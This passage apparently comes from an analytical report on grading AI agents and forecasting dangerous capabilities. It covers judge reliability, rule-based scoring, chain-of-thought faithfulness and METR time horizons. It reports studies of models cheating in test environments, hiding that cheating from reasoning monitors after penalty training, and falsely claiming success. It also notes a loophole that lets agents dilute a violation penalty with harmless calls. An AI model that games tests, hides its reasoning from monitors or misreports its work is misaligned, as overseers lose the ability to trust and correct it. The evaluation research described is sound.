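The closest experiment used a false verdict instead of the real outcome. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judge models tools to inspect an agent's environment. They had each judge grade a run three times and took the majority verdict. Then they repeated the grading with a note claiming that a domain expert had already reached the opposite verdict. With the note, the judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts.

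In one run, an agent had moved 200 rows into a new database. A judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived both with and without the note, but with the note it lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70 and failed the run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 usually failed in this way. They had investigated and reached the right conclusion before making 67% to 75% of their harmful changes. Even a remark from a reviewer who admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

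The Claude judges changed their verdicts more often in cases they had investigated for longer. Difficult cases take longer and leave more room for doubt, so this doesn't mean that investigating made the judges easier to sway. But it does show that giving a judge tools and time is not enough to make its verdicts reliable.

A real outcome might sway a judge even more than a false note, because it is true and often relevant. If Tuesday's revenue is wrong, a judge has good reason to look at what the agent did on Tuesday. But knowing the outcome may also bias its view of whether an earlier decision was reasonable. Qin and colleagues have their judge finish its checklist before a program adds the official result. Hiding the result is harder when the transcript reveals it, for example in the output of a final test. In that case, an evaluator could cut the transcript off after each important decision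 and ask the judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew.

### Checks without a judge

*GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) replaces the judge with a program. For each type of task, a contract specifies which records the agent must check, which ones it may use, and any limits on time and access. The software drafts the contract from an observed run, and a person corrects it. The program then compares the contract with the log of what the agent searched for, opened and cited. The same log and contract always produce the same score.

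The test used a simulated company with 22,530 events over 60 days. One question was whether somebody had created a particular page in the company's internal wiki. The agent, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, answered that nobody had, but the page existed and the agent had never opened it. Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, acting as judges, scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85.

This example is weaker evidence against judge models than it seems. The two judges saw only the question and the agent's answer, not the log or the right answer, so they had no way to find the error. Mohammadi's judge also lacked the information it needed when it saw only the reply, and the same model did well once it could read the steps. The example is a good reason to give graders the log, but it doesn't show that a program reads the log better than a judge does.

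Flynt's overall score for a run is

(w₁ × answer score + w₂ × evidence score) × (1 − v)²

where v is the share of tool calls that broke a limit. Questions about whether something is missing put a weight of 0.3 on the answer and 0.7 on the evidence. The agent in the wiki example scored 0 for its answer and 0.273 for its evidence and broke no limits, so its total was 0.191. The penalty has a loophole, since v is a share. One forbidden lookup in four calls multiplies the score by 0.56, but one in 100 multiplies it by 0.98, so an agent could soften the penalty by making lots of harmless searches.

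Programs like this work well for rules about access, timing and required checks, but a contract has the same gaps as any other list of rules. The programs also can't measure style or creativity, detect evidence that reached the agent by a route the log doesn't cover, or check whether the agent understood what it opened. In another of Flynt's examples, the agent opened a ticket that listed the connection it was looking for, didn't follow it up and concluded that there was no connection, yet it still scored 0.637 for its evidence.

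### Is the written reasoning faithful?

An agent's written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the action. Reasoning can be unfaithful without being a deliberate lie. For example, a model may reach an answer first and then write a plausible argument for it.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what changed their answers. They slipped hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in environments with a planted way to cheat. The models learned to use it more than 99% of the time, but in most of the environments they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

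METR objected later that year that such hints are simple enough for a model to use without writing anything down. When it tested models on clues that took several steps to work out, their written reasoning nearly always showed that they had used the clues. This is encouraging for long tasks, where an agent has to keep track of its plans somewhere. But an agent may make a short decision, such as skipping Tuesday, without writing it down.

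Faithfulness also depends on whether a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, which a 2026 benchmark called CoTControl measures. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. High control doesn't prove that a model hides anything, but it makes reasoning with no sign of misbehavior weaker evidence that the model behaved well.

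### A penalty on reasoning

In October 2026 Google published an example of how training can make reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives the details. According to the passage Cheng quotes, the run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

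During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

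Cheating had risen by about a quarter, but an evaluator who counted only the mentions would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half. If the 26% applies to the number of cheated solutions, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. On that reading, silent cheating roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned cheating fell by about a tenth.

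In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested monitors on a coding agent that had learned two ways to cheat. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating, compared with 60% for one that saw only its actions. But when the researchers trained an agent with a penalty for reasoning about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating.

Rewarding or penalizing a model's reasoning changes the model, while reading it after a run does not. Google therefore avoids penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can easily reward reasoning by accident, for example by using a process reward model that reads the whole transcript and so rewards good-looking reasoning as well as good actions. They can create the same pressure more slowly if they keep adjusting the training until an audit of the reasoning comes back clean. To reduce the risk,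 they can hide the reasoning from whatever assigns the reward and keep the audit's results out of training decisions where possible.

### Actions, reasoning or both

Flynt scores only observable behavior, so that the score doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is faithful. Judges' mistakes are another reason to do this. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge accepted the claim and passed the run. Qin and colleagues guard against this by telling their judge to count tool outputs and file contents as evidence, but not the agent's claims.

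The best argument for reading an agent's reasoning is that identical actions can have different causes. The pipeline agent may have forgotten to check Tuesday's figures, or it may have skipped the check because it suspected they would not match. The action log is the same in both cases, but the reasoning might show which one happened. Both deserve the same score for conduct, but a developer would want to fix them differently. Reasoning can also reveal that an agent failed a dangerous task on purpose, which would otherwise look like a lack of ability.

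The two positions are easier to reconcile than they seem, because an agent's statement that it will copy the expected answer into its code is strong evidence of misconduct, while the absence of anything suspicious in its reasoning is only weak evidence of good conduct. So it makes sense to score the actions, and to let the reasoning trigger a closer look or lower a score but never raise one.

Evaluators can estimate how much cheating they miss only if they also check the actions. If 10% of runs contain an open admission of cheating and a model cheats silently at the rate Google first measured, the true rate of cheating is about 11.3%. At the later rate, it is 15.7%. The share of cheating that is silent can change whenever a developer changes the training, so a figure from one model may be wrong for the next.

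Future models may also write down less of their reasoning. *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (Slashdot, September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) objected that this could make monitoring difficult or impossible, and argued that better monitoring might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. If models write down less of their reasoning, evaluators will have to rely more on the log of actions, even where it doesn't show why the model took them.

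## How scoring choices change forecasts of dangerous capability

Developers need time to build the safeguards that a capability threshold calls for, so they want to know when a model is likely to cross it, as well as whether one already has. The best-known forecasts extrapolate METR's time horizons. Pass marks, cheating and the choice of tasks all affect these forecasts, and some choices move the predicted date by years.

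### How METR calculates a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) collected 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had skilled professionals attempt most of them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by the people who succeeded, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the length is two hours. The tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours. Each agent attempted each task about eight times.

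The calculation requires every run to be scored as a pass or a fail. Many tasks are either right or wrong, but others get a continuous score, such as how fast the agent made a program run. For these, Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark that represents human performance. On the seven research tasks from RE-Bench, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that scores just below that average gets a zero, the same as an agent that did nothing.

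They then fit a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, whatever β is. An agent with a horizon of two hours and a β of 1 should pass 67% of one-hour tasks, 33% of four-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

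The same formula gives the horizon at any other success rate p, as METR (2026) explained in a March note on its modelling assumptions:

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the agent in the example has a horizon of 30 minutes. If β were 0.6, it would be 12 minutes.

A horizon of two hours means that an agent's success rate averages about 50% across tasks that take people two hours, though the rate can vary widely from task to task. It doesn't mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who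 kept retrying would gain only on the tasks with mixed results.

### From horizons to dates

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 (confidence interval 166 to 240 days). They trust this trend more than any single horizon, because easy tasks in the test suite raise every model's horizon together without changing the slope.

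To forecast when models will reach a longer horizon, multiply the doubling time by the number of doublings still to go:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)

OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 110 minutes. A month of full-time work is 167 hours, which is 91 times longer, or 6.5 doublings. If the horizon doubles every 207 days, a model would reach one month in December 2028. Kwa and colleagues gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2031 for this milestone.

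In January 2026, METR (2026) noted that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, when a doubling time of 207 days would have given a factor of 2.5. Horizons had therefore doubled about every three and a half months. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes progress as still fast but getting harder to measure. The original paper said that the trend might have sped up since 2024, but its forecast range still relied mostly on the longer history.

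### One model, three horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

METR normally counts a cheated run as a failure. It also calculated the horizon in two other ways. The last two columns below show how long it would take to get from each horizon to 167 hours if horizons doubled every seven months or every four:

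| Cheated runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Wait at seven months | Wait at four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 27 months | 16 months |
| Dropped | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 9 months | 5 months |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | None | None |

For the same model and the same runs, the forecast date for a month-long horizon was therefore either more than a year away or already past, depending on the scoring choice. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is nearly six years of full-time work.

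METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because so few of them are long. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to only 31. If an agent passes nearly all of those, the data do little to limit the estimated horizon, which can far exceed the length of the longest task.

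Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* says that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Under the most generous scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Sol would be far ahead of both.

Dropping the cheated runs can bias an agent's measured success rate. Suppose an agent attempts an eight-hour task ten times. It passes honestly three times, fails honestly twice and cheats five times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluator drops the cheated runs. The 60% figure is fair only if the agent would have done as well without cheating in those five runs as it did in the others. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, 60% is too high. For GPT-5.6 Sol, dropping the cheated runs also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that mattered most.

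### Does a cheat show ability?

Finding a hole in a test environment takes skill. A model that hides an exploit in its submission has demonstrated part of the ability needed to carry out a cyberattack or escape its developer's control, so it would be odd for someone worried about either risk to record this as a failure.

The objection is that a time horizon gives an agent credit for the length of the intended task, even when the agent takes a shortcut. Suppose an expert needs eight hours to solve a task but only ten minutes to find the file with the answer. An agent that finds the file has shown it can do ten minutes' work, but it gets credit for eight hours. Many of these shortcuts, such as reading the answer in the grader's source code, also exist only because the task is a test, so they wouldn't help someone trying to make a pathogen.

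For forecasts of AI research or biology, the objection seems right in most cases. But a model that finds a shortcut may not try the intended solution, so counting the run as a failure probably underestimates its ability to do the task without cheating. METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people review the ones flagged, but any cheating they miss counts as a full success and raises the estimate.

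The standard rule also makes the horizon depend partly on how well the model follows instructions. METR believes that prompts and exact task wording affect how often a model cheats. In Kouremetis's hacking tests, stricter instructions cut cheating by about three-quarters. If similar instructions worked on GPT-5.6 Sol, its horizon could rise or fall without any change in what the model can do. The model also behaved differently when OpenAI simulated real coding tasks from its employees. According to Transformer, it did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one of every 400 of those tasks.

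A better approach is to measure the ability to complete the task separately from the ability to find the exploit. An evaluator could rerun the task without the loophole and also count the exploit as its own task, whose length is the time an expert would need to find it.

### The shape of the curve

METR's March note shows how much the fitted curve affects a model's estimated time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 then had the longest 50% horizon, about 12 hours. Changing the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, lowered its horizon to nine hours.

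This happens because the fitted curve for a strong agent predicts success on nearly every short task. A few careless failures on easy tasks make the fitted slope gentler, so the curve also falls more slowly at the long end, where there are few tasks to correct it. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon rose instead, almost doubling to more than two hours.

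*How to game the METR plot* describes a different distortion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes because it passed none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which lowered the whole curve. The post criticizes this part of the result for depending on only 14 tasks.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR tested the curves by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. Giving every model the same slope produced the best predictions. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian improved on that version by letting difficulty rise unevenly with human time, instead of linearly with its logarithm.

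Because difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, they conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but equal numbers of doublings needn't be equal amounts of progress, and nearly four of the doublings on METR's chart fall in that 2-to-30-minute range. A forecast of month-long horizons assumes that difficulty will keep rising at the familiar rate beyond 30 hours, but the March suite had no tasks long enough to test this.

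According to the note, the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of curve. When METR left out the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of the removal of RE-Bench. On four RE-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had passed between 0% and 50% of runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100%. These tasks have continuous scores and a pass mark, so a moderate improvement may have raised nearly every run above the mark. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks.

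The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carries this uncertainty through the whole calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version. One untested possibility is that more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

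### Reliability and token limits

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, but the two doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 and 207 days. Requiring more reliability therefore moved the forecast date for a given horizon later but barely changed the growth rate. The delay can be long, since Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, a tenth of its 50% horizon.

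The UK's AI Security Institute uses the 80% standard for its cyber time horizons and limits each run to 2.5 million tokens. It has revised its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7. At the new rate, the horizon would grow tenfold in 16 months instead of 27.

The institute's 80% reliability requirement and its token limit both give lower horizons than an attacker might get. An attacker who can retry unnoticed doesn't need 80% reliability, and one with money can buy more tokens. Under the limit, a run that was making steady progress when its tokens ran out counts as a failure. If newer models make better use of long runs than older ones, a fixed limit will also make progress look slower than it is for a well-funded attacker. However, the limit keeps comparisons between models fair and the tests affordable.

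Expressing each choice as a delay makes it easier to compare them:

| Choice | Change in horizon | Delay if horizons double every seven months | Delay if they double every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different curve (largest effect on recent models) | 35% lower | 4 months | 2 months |
| Private tasks only, Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% lower | 5 months | 3 months |
| Human times wrong by a typical personal difference | 2.3 times lower | 8 months | 5 months |
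| Maintainers' verdicts instead of tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 times lower | 18 months | 10 months |
| 80% success instead of 50%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 times lower | 23 months | 13 months |
| Cheating fails instead of passing, GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 times lower | 32 months | 18 months |

These delays apply only if a scoring choice changes every model's horizon by the same factor. If it affects only the newest models, it also changes the slope of the trend. Suppose one model has a horizon of one hour and another, released two years later, has a horizon of 16 hours, so horizons double every six months. If counting the newer model's cheated runs as successes makes its horizon 24 times longer, the doubling time falls to 2.8 months, and every later date in the forecast becomes earlier by more than the table shows.

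### Work that a program can't grade

These horizons all come mainly from tasks that a program can check. METR's November update added tasks that would take people far longer and some that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the judgment tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

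METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing them, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A design can apparently clear METR's bar without being useful to the people who might run it. Counting useful designs would therefore show no progress, even though the grades rose from below the bar to above it.

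Neither result gives a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. This is a problem for forecasts of automated AI research, because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research and no program can check that choice when it is made.

Horizons measured on real work are also shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure for its own work and 41 times longer than Google's. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 33 corresponds to about 20 months of progress. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring, because the companies' tasks are different from METR's and messier. The extrapolated figures also come from a general index of AI capability, not from direct tests of these models on METR's tasks.

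The research group Epoch AI tested current models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its capability index. This result is useful for anyone thinking of replacing an employee but less useful for forecasting, because a pass mark that every model misses can't show how quickly models are approaching it.

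### A forecast that has come due

Forecasts of ordinary benchmark scores are easier to check. In February 2025, Govind Pimpale and colleagues predicted how well agents would do on three benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix software bugs. They used a straight line to predict a model's rating in a public contest where people compare chatbots' answers from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to predict its benchmark score from that rating. The curve keeps the forecast between 0% and 100%.

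Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by the start of 2026, an agent with little special tuning would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would score 87%. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, and a very simple agent built on the same model scored about 74%. The forecast for the best agents was six points too high, while the one for simple agents was 20 points too low. They had warned that their method might be too conservative because it left out the gains from letting models reason for longer.

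This is respectable for one of the first attempts at such a forecast, but it covered only how many patches would pass the tests. The maintainers in METR's study would have merged far fewer, so even a perfect prediction of the score would have been little help in estimating when agents could do a maintainer's job.

### Milestones and full success

Suppose that a government wants to know when an agent will be able to complete a dangerous ten-step project in half of its runs. Evaluators test one new model each January and run each model 100 times. These results are invented:

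| Model tested in | Average share of milestones | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 50% | 1% |
| January 2025 | 67% | 2% |
| January 2026 | 80% | 4% |

The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening. The odds roughly double each year on both measures, from 1:1 to 2:1 to 4:1 for milestones and from 1:99 to 2:98 to 4:96 for finished runs.

A forecaster who scores finished runs and assumes that the odds will keep doubling predicts that they will reach 1:1 in the middle of 2030. A forecaster who scores milestones must first choose the average score that would indicate the same ability. If that average is 90%, the odds have to reach 9:1, which happens in March 2027. The two forecasts are more than three years apart, even though they use the same runs and the same rate of improvement.

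The milestone date depends on a number that the forecaster assumed. Choosing 95% instead of 90% moves the date to April 2028. Existing data can't show which number is right. No model has yet come close to finishing half of its runs, so nobody has seen what average such a model would have.

The other date's weakness is that it relies on only seven finished runs in total. If the latest model had finished seven of its 100 runs instead of four, which could easily happen by chance, the forecast would move from the middle of 2030 to September 2028. Models could also suddenly overcome a bottleneck, as the attack on The Last Ones suggests, and then even the milestone date might be too late.

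The evaluators could narrow the gap between the two forecasts by finding the step where most runs stop and forecasting the pass rate on that step alone. This would give them more successes to work with than counting finished runs, and the easy steps wouldn't inflate the score. They should also publish both forecasts, since a single date wouldn't show how much the forecast depends on the scoring choice.

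### Ruling out a threshold

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how these scores inform a decision. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months. No benchmark measures this directly, so evaluators use easier tasks, reasoning that a model that can't reliably do a few days of research engineering can't run a whole research program.

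A horizon of 11.3 hours supports that argument, but 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, does not. METR still concluded that the model was below the Critical level. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of competing models.

The conclusion was probably right, since GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at the well-defended Zero Energy network. But relying on the trend is uncomfortable, because evaluators most need to catch a model that jumps ahead of it. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

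Ruling out a danger calls for a high estimate of what a model can do. If even the high estimate is below the threshold, the developer can release the model without the extra safeguards. METR's usual treatment of cheating gives a low estimate, which is reasonable for tracking honest progress but is the wrong way to lean here. Other choices tilt the decision too:

| Choice | Likelier error at a threshold | Reason |
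|---|---|---|
| Average milestones | False alarm | Easy steps hide the one that still stops the agent |
| Finished runs only | Late warning | Rare successes don't show up in a small test |
| Cheating counts as failure | Missed danger | The agent might have succeeded honestly, or the exploit may itself be dangerous |
| Cheating counts as success | False alarm | The shortcut may exist only in the test |
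| 80% success instead of 50% | Missed danger | Some attackers can keep trying |
| Tests instead of expert review | False alarm | Work can pass the tests without being usable |

An evaluator can't avoid both false alarms and missed capabilities with one score. Evaluators could use two, one for a lower threshold like Google's "alert thresholds" and one for the final threshold. A false alarm at the alert threshold leads only to some extra testing, so milestone scoring and lenient rules about cheating work well there. Requiring a full success before declaring that the final threshold has been reached is safer if the developer started preparing at the alert threshold.
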